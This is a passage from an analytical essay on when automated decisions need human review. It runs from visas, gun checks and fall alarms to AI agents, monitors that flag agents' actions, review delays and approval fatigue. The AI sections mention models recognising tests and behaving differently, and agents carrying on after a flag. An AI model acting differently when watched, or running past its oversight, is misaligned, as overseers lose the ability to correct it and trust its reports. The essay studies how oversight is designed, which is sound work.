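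Sending fewer cases to human reviewers during a surge keeps the queue short but means accepting more errors. This is sensible when the extra cases are ordinary. But in an event like the San Francisco blackout, the conditions that cause the surge can also make the software less reliable. Unless the system raises its estimate of its own error rate, it will let dangerous cases through just when they become common. A service can guard against this by reserving some reviewers for cases that software must never decide alone.

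The cases a system refers to people also determine what it can learn. If it gets feedback only on reviewed cases and becomes wrongly confident about one kind of case, it will stop referring that kind and never get the feedback needed to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues address this by having the system use worst-case assumptions for any kind of case on which it has little evidence.

### When the person acts

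| Design | Mechanism | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Nothing happens until a person agrees | The action could do severe, lasting harm and waiting does little |
| Veto window | The action goes ahead after a fixed time unless a person stops it | Reviewers can spot most errors within the window |
| Provisional action | The system takes a reversible step at once, and a person soon confirms or undoes it | Delay is harmful and the step is easy to undo |
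| Time limit with a safe default | The system asks a person, and takes the less harmful option if nobody answers | One option is harmless for at least a while |
| Limits set in advance | People decide beforehand what the system may do alone | There are only seconds to act and the situation is predictable |
| Sampling audit | Decisions take effect, and a person later checks a random share | There are many similar decisions, each minor and correctable |

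Canada uses **prior approval** for visa refusals, which only an officer can issue. Prior approval fails when officers have too many files to read properly, because applicants then wait for a check that catches few errors.

American gun sales have a **veto window**. A licensed dealer must request a background check, and FBI staff look into any record that needs more research. If they haven't reached an answer after three business days, the dealer may generally complete the sale. *Questions and answers*, guidance from the federal firearms agency ATF, still explains how dealers should record such sales.

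*Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), a petition from the gun-control group Giffords, reports that the FBI couldn't resolve 261,312 checks in time in 2019. *Fast Facts* (2021), from the industry's trade association, NSSF, reports that the FBI asked the firearms agency to retrieve guns in 2,898 cases in 2019 because the buyer turned out to be ineligible. The association puts this at 0.01 per cent of all checks, but it is 1.1 per cent of the checks that ran out of time. Even that understates the risk per sale, because some dealers choose to wait for the result before selling.

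The window protects lawful buyers from an endless wait. But the most complicated records take the longest to research, so the sales most in need of review may be the most likely to go through without it, and getting a gun back is much harder than stopping the sale.

Banks use **provisional action** when software temporarily blocks a card after a suspicious purchase and texts the customer. If she confirms the purchase, the card works again within minutes. The block stops being temporary if she is abroad without a signal or can't get through on the bank's busy phone line. Even a block that is later lifted can have irreversible effects, such as making her miss the last train because she couldn't pay for it.

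*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for overseeing security software, suggests giving provisional actions an expiry date. Software that detects an attack could block an internet address by itself, and the block would lapse automatically. A wrongly blocked user would then regain access even if everyone had forgotten about the case, but an attacker who waited could also return.

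Many trains have a **time limit with a safe default**. If the driver doesn't respond to a periodic signal in time, the train brakes. This works well when a driver has collapsed, but less well when she presses the button out of habit, like a reviewer who approves everything.

Earthquake warning systems act within limits that people set in advance. Sensors near the source pick up weak, fast-moving waves, and places further away may get a few seconds before the strong shaking arrives. That is too short for anyone to approve a response, so engineers decide beforehand that a warning may brake trains or open fire station doors that could otherwise jam. A false warning then delays trains or opens doors needlessly. Engineers would not allow a warning to trigger a hospital evacuation, because a false one could injure patients.

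Ghanem calls such limits an "action envelope". The system must get approval before doing anything outside the envelope, even when there is no time to wait. An envelope can still fail if it limits each action but not their combined effect, as happened with the original MCAS software on the 737 MAX.

**Sampling audits** can show whether automation is still safe. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a method for banks that lets software approve or block payments only in score ranges where enough recent random audits have found few errors. People decide the rest. Deng tested the method on three sets of past transactions, with simulated audits.

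| Data | Decided automatically | Total human workload, including audits |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% |

In the last row, people had to decide fewer than one case in five, and audits made up more than half of their work. Too many audits use up the time that automation was meant to save, but cutting them too far delays the evidence that would justify automation.

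Audit results also lag, because a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it. Deng proves that old audits can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. A bank facing a new kind of scam should therefore send more cases to human reviewers before audits confirm the problem.

### When only refusals need a person

In asymmetric review, a person reviews a case only if the system would decide it one way, usually against the applicant. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a version of this for visitor visas. Its software sorts applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), no automated tool can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

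Even for approvals, an officer still decides whether a visitor is admissible and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. Software can give the final approval in some cases for electronic travel authorizations, which are a lighter requirement.

This arrangement gets straightforward applicants through faster, and no one is refused a visa because of a computer's mistake. Officers also have more time for everyone else, so the slower group may wait less than before, though the arrangement can still treat that group unfairly.

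Suppose 20 of every 100 applications deserve refusal and the software clears 40 of the good ones. Officers used to see one bad application in five and now see one in three. If this makes them more suspicious, good applicants in the slower group will suffer, although their applications haven't changed. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* reports that officers approve most of the cases passed to them by a similar tool for visitors already in Canada.

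*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRCC also keeps the sorting rules from the officers. This should reduce automation bias, but critics doubt it is enough. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, one immigration lawyer argues that officers look for reasons to refuse files flagged as high-risk, and cites internal figures suggesting they spend less than two minutes on each application. Another notes that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them. IRCC replies that its tools don't make or alter decisions, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

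Some of the rules that decide who gets the fast route come from machine learning on past files. If officers once refused people from certain countries too readily, the software may class few applicants from those countries as routine. A parliamentary committee examined low approval rates for French-speaking African students in 2022 and concluded that racial bias was a factor. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined the newer sorting system. Bias in that system is therefore unproven, but Canada's immigration department (IRCC) could test for it by comparing waits and approvals for applicants with similar files and different nationalities.

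The official risk assessment gives little weight to the harm of waiting. It rates the system's impact as moderate and reversible, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues compared the assessment with Reddit posts by applicants, including one from a pregnant woman trying to get her parents into Canada before the birth. A visa that arrives after the birth can't make up for their absence. People who post about their visas aren't typical applicants, so the posts show kinds of harm that the assessment missed, but not how common those harms are.

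Asymmetric review, in which software can approve cases but only a person can refuse them, is unsafe when a wrong approval can do serious damage. A wrongly approved gun sale may endanger people other than the buyer, and a scan wrongly cleared as normal can leave a cancer untreated. Lenders can also harm borrowers by approving loans they can't repay. Designers should therefore compare the harm from wrong approvals with the harm from wrong refusals. In Canada, a wrongly approved eligibility check does less damage because officers carry out the security checks and can reconsider eligibility.

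### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a safe default only when the machine can stay where it is without causing harm. A train that brakes when its driver doesn't respond is usually safer, but if it is on fire in a tunnel, it should continue to the exit. A lift that stops between floors during an earthquake traps its passengers, so it should go to the nearest floor and open its doors. The San Francisco blackout showed that a driverless car needs a default that gets it out of traffic, and that its operator needs to know what happens when the whole fleet uses that default at once.

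The same difficulty arises in computer security. Disconnecting an infected computer stops an attack from spreading, but in a hospital that computer may be showing a patient's heart rate. Ghanem would let software disconnect a working system without a person's approval only if the software can restore the system automatically and someone has tested that it does.

A default can also be safe at first and harmful later. Holding a suspicious transfer for an hour rarely hurts anyone, but holding it until tomorrow could make a customer lose a house she was about to buy. The bank could hold all suspicious transfers for an hour, then release the small ones and call the customers who are sending large amounts. Applying one permanent default to every transfer would be worse for one of these groups.

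### Choosing a design for a fall alarm

Suppose a company gives older people a pendant that detects falls. An operator can call the wearer first, or the software can send an ambulance crew at once. In this invented example, 10 of every 100 alarms come from people who are hurt and 90 are false, often because someone dropped the pendant.

- **Urgency:** each minute of delay costs a hurt person 10 units of harm. Leaving her without help costs 1,000.
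- **Reversibility:** a crew can turn back. A recalled crew costs 10, and a completed needless visit costs 60.
- **Reviewer accuracy:** operators recognise 98 per cent of injuries and 95 per cent of false alarms.
- **Surge capacity:** an operator normally has an answer within 3 minutes, but in a storm it takes 30, by which time any crew has arrived.

The software can also tell strong alarms, where a hard impact is followed by no movement, from weak ones. Fifteen of the 100 alarms are strong, and they include 8 of the 10 injuries. In a mixed design, a crew sets off at once after a strong alarm while an operator calls, and weak alarms wait for the operator.

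| Design | Harm per 100 alarms, ordinary day | Harm per 100 alarms, storm |
|---|---|---|
| Always send a crew, no operator | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Operator decides first | 770 | 3,470 |
| Always send a crew, operator can recall it | 1,325 | 5,400 |
| Mixed design | 597 | 1,309 |

The company should choose the mixed design. On an ordinary day, sending a crew before the operator answers is worthwhile if the chance of injury is above 24 per cent. That chance is 53 per cent for strong alarms and about 2 per cent for weak ones. During a storm, a needless visit is more harmful because crews may be needed elsewhere. If that harm were 300 instead of 60, the threshold would be 47 per cent, and strong alarms would only just exceed it.

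A time limit on the weak alarms would increase harm in a storm. If the software sent a crew whenever no operator had answered within 10 minutes, the harm from these alarms would rise from 889 to 5,180, because the queue would move from the operators to the ambulances. An automatic call that asks wearers to press a button if they are unhurt would be a better default. Operators could then start with the people who hadn't pressed it.

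On an ordinary day, the operators' accuracy matters even more than their speed. If they recognised only 90 per cent of injuries, the harm from missed ones would rise from 200 to 1,000. The company could reduce this risk by letting operators send a crew on a suspicion but requiring them to speak to the wearer before recalling one.

### What to measure

The company would have to replace these invented figures with its own. Any service that uses human review should measure:

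- the time from the system's output to the person's answer, including the queue, for the slowest cases as well as the average;
- how much harm each minute of waiting does, and to whom;
- how many wrong outputs reviewers correct and how many right ones they spoil;
- the error rate in cases that nobody reviews, from a random sample;
- how often a time limit runs out, and what happens after the default takes effect;
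- how often staff undo a provisional action, how long that takes, and which losses remain;
- the number of requests in the busiest hour, the number reviewers can handle, and how soon extra staff can start;
- differences in waits and errors between groups of people.

The operator should also run a drill with many simulated requests at once, because results from an ordinary month won't show how well the service handles a surge. Alarm records also omit falls that never set off an alarm. To count those, the company would have to ask its customers or the hospitals that treated them.

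## Does the same reasoning hold for AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending emails. As with a benefit claim or a fire alarm, anyone deciding whether to require review must weigh the harm from waiting against the errors that review prevents. But a caseworker reviews one decision per claim, while an agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Each action builds on earlier ones, a reviewer has little time to check each one, and the agent may keep working during the review.

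### Errors that later steps build on

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 69 steps without an error is just under half. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from some errors and one error can make the next more likely. In the paper's example with recovery, a run that is free of errors has a 3 per cent chance of picking one up at each step. An uncorrected error then has a 5 per cent chance per step of causing an irreversible failure.

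The first and last rows of the table use their recovery rates, and the middle row applies the same model to a slower correction.

| Chance per step of correcting an error | Average wait for a correction | Runs without irreversible failure after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 11% |
| 5% | 20 steps | 31% |
| 25% | 4 steps | 64% |

Correcting an AI agent's errors after 4 steps instead of 20 doubles the share of runs that don't fail, even though just as many errors occur. Late review therefore does more harm with AI agents than it would if each decision were independent.

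Wang and colleagues also had an AI system trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the runs with numbered steps, the original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72 per cent of all 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents fail, and no human annotators repeated the tracing. The results suggest that a person who reads only the finished work will often start reviewing long after the original error.

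Requiring a person to approve every step involves her earlier but may show her too little context. Suppose a manager tells an agent not to let contractors see salaries. The agent asks to copy a spreadsheet into a project folder and, an hour later, to share that folder with a contractor. Each request looks harmless by itself, but together they could expose the salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a display that shows what the pending action would result in when combined with earlier ones. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than reviewers who saw the same evidence in a full log, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals.

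### What people catch when they approve each step

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users review carelessly. The company therefore gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands. An automatic check, which the company has since made the default for many users, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

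People refused only six commands that the automatic check would have let through. Adding a person behind the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, or about one more in every 175. That is a very small improvement compared with all the interruptions.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because its product gets more done when nobody interrupts it. The testers also didn't risk losing their own projects. The company doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands, so the experiment measures only one of the two kinds of error.

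The experiment also gives some evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

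Smaller studies have similar findings. Only 3 of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Fatigue and poor information make each other worse, since users have little reason to read requests they can't understand.

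#### Fewer requests, but no better decisions

If fatigue were the whole problem, people who saw fewer requests would decide better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

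| How people gave permission | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model screened the actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of their rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why these participants were more lenient than the others.

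The session lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as a failure to block the call. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people will use the time they save to think harder about the remaining requests.

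#### Careful checking takes time

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the basic tests. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79 per cent of the misses, they were confident that the code met all the requirements. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time went on the repair, but a reviewer also needs longer to test code properly than to glance at it.

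Visible failures made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed half of the hidden faults that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The experiment needs repeating because there were so few cases.

Asking people to approve larger units of work may help. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They may reject plans more for taste than for safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools in which one approval of a plan replaces an approval of each step. The person then waits less often, but she decides before anyone knows what the agent will encounter.

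### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

An organisation can also let an agent finish its work and send only the doubtful results to a person. How much review this requires depends on how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan.

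Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off below which a clinician would review the verdict. They then tested the cut-off on the other half, requiring strong statistical evidence that the agent and clinician together would be right at least 76 per cent of the time.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
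| Verdicts sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts not sent, calculated from the results | 78% | 84% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, needed a third more human review than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to meet the same target, although the two were almost equally accurate on their own. Low confidence was a better sign of a mistake in Sonnet 5 than in GPT-5.4. The difference in waiting time could be much larger than a third. If each system handled 30 audits an hour and sent those needing review to the earlier reviewer, who can handle 12 an hour, the average time in her queue and under review would be 19 minutes with Sonnet 5 and more than four hours with GPT-5.4.

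Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90 per cent of reviewed cases right, whichever cases they received. But no clinician reviewed the cases in the study, and cases an agent is unsure about may be harder than average. The calculation also includes a cost for each review but not for the time a case waits. The figures therefore support choosing an agent partly by how well it recognises its own mistakes, but they don't show that a hospital could meet the target with these amounts of review.

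### When the agent keeps acting

In the cases so far, the agent or its finished work waits for a person. AI companies also run agents that keep working while other AI systems monitor them and flag suspicious behaviour. When people are slow to review those flags, the harm comes from what the agent does in the meantime rather than from waiting.

| | The agent pauses for approval | The agent continues after a flag |
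|---|---|---|
| What builds up during the wait | Harm from leaving the task undone | Harm from what the agent does next |
| If nobody answers | The task stays undone | The agent carries on |
| How to reduce the harm without faster reviewers | Let safe actions proceed | Pause the agent automatically |

When an AI agent pauses for human review, the only harm is often lost time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the AI safety company Apollo Research, cites a figure from Anthropic that its agents' sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Such delays matter a lot to a company racing its competitors, but unfinished code rarely hurts anyone. Review is much more urgent when an agent is damaging a database while the warning about it sits in a queue.

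*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person who arrives after the damage isn't really in control. Yet people often step in after the agent has acted. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while their agents worked and mostly reviewed the results.

#### Why publish the time to review and fix?

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI companies report how long their staff take to deal with problems that monitors have correctly flagged. This includes the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of a review, and from the start of the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that published only the time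 until the review began would have reported a quick response.

The argument for publishing the total is that governments can't otherwise tell whether people at these companies still have time to intervene. A sudden rise would warn them that reviewers were overwhelmed. Anthropic's staff read about 50 flagged records of agents' work a week, after software has filtered roughly 100,000. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed a person, staff would take nearly two years to clear them at that rate. The company would surely add people in an emergency, but outsiders don't know how many or how soon.

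A short time isn't always a good sign, though, because a company could achieve it by reviewing carelessly or by making its monitors less sensitive so they raise fewer flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also warns that long times could push companies to let AI agents resolve the flags, and recommends that companies report such cases separately. It proposes also measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. Companies would find it much harder to do well on both measures with hasty reviews.

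Pausing a flagged agent before reviewing it can limit the harm done during the review, whereas publishing how long reviews take doesn't shorten them. Suppose a review takes three hours, during which a dangerous run would do 300 units of harm and pausing a harmless one would do 3. Pausing then does less harm on average than letting the agent run if more than about one flag in a hundred is correct.

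### Cyber defence

Some attacks on computers leave no time for a person to approve the response. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that AI agents have now attempted to hack government websites and outside companies. An agent can try its next step long before an analyst reads the first alarm, so there is a strong case for letting defensive software disconnect a machine immediately.

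Disconnecting machines can do serious harm too. In May 2021 Ireland's health service switched off its computer systems to contain a ransomware attack. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper. People made that decision in response to a real attack, but software that could shut systems down without human approval might cause the same disruption over a false alarm.

An example with invented numbers shows why the right answer differs between machines on the same network. Suppose one alarm in ten is a real attack, a real attack does 10 units of harm per minute, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to judge an alarm correctly. Waiting for her then causes an average of 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20 units of harm per alarm.

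| | Harm from a needless disconnection | Average harm if software disconnects at once | Average harm if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Server that shows patients' heart rates | 500 | 450 | 20 |

The software should disconnect the laptop at once but ask a person before disconnecting the server. If attacks became ten times as fast, the harm from waiting would rise from 20 to 200, and the software should still ask about the server. The hospital could reduce the harm by preparing. If the bedside monitors kept working without the server, so that the harm from a needless disconnection was only 20, the software could safely disconnect the server at once. A tested automatic way to restore the server, which Ghanem requires, would also help.

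### The case for letting routine actions through

One position is that agents should take routine, reversible actions without approval so that people can concentrate on the rest. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them hard to undo, and its supervisor has 20 minutes to review them. She has six seconds per action if she reviews them all, but five minutes per action if she reviews only those four. The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that she would miss most problems in six seconds. Five minutes may also be too short, since the programmers who fixed hidden faults needed longer.

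For this to work, somebody has to identify the actions that are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable, instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky. For example, deleting a file that has a backup is much less risky than deleting the only copy.

Software that sorts actions makes mistakes as well. Yan built a classifier that reads the description of each tool an agent can use, and simulated a rule forbidding one category of action at a time. The classifier failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11 per cent, because the classifier made many of its errors with high confidence. Yan concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to be the only protection. Anthropic likewise still advises people to review high-stakes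 changes to live systems themselves.

### The case for waiting when errors are hard to predict

The opposing view is that nobody knows an agent's error rate well enough to rely on it. A factory can test a pump sensor and expect it to perform the same way next week. But according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, developers can't guarantee that an agent has the aims they intended, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Three hundred correct results in a row would then show how the agent acts in what looks like a test, and it may act differently later. If its error rate changes when nobody is checking, those results can't be used to calculate the break-even delay.

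Shared errors are a separate problem, and they arise even if an agent's aims are right. A thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day, so reviewers who keep up with the usual number of errors can face a surge as sudden as the one during the San Francisco blackout.

Copies of an AI agent are also poor at checking each other, because they tend to miss the same errors. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, 1 per cent of errors get past both. If the second check misses 80 per cent of the errors that got past the first, 8 per cent get past both. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how a second check performs on the errors the first one missed, and giving it evidence that the first did not use. A person who is less accurate than the software on average may still be valuable as a second check if she makes different mistakes.

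On this view, a wait can be justified even when it does harm. For example, Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, so some useful work will go undone. That is reasonable for most office tasks, where failure means someone has to finish the job by hand. It is harder to accept when an unfinished task endangers somebody, and for those cases the rules should specify in advance what the model may do in an emergency.

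The two positions conflict less than they seem. Uncertain aims are a weak reason to require human approval for every edit to a draft people can restore, but a strong reason to require it for actions that would make the agent harder to correct later, such as giving it wider access or weakening its monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, including large training runs and the internal release of new agents. Delaying a weeks-long training run by a day does little harm compared with a mistake that later models might inherit.

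The report also gives shutting down agents as an example of a decision to reserve for people. Requiring approval for every shutdown would prolong the harm from an agent that is misbehaving. It would be safer to let a monitor pause the agent at once and require a person's approval before it resumes.

Reviewing these few decisions protects people only if the reviewers would notice a bad proposal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends that companies test this by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. If senior staff approved most of the flawed ones, as the testers did with the dangerous commands, waiting for their approval would give a company very little protection.
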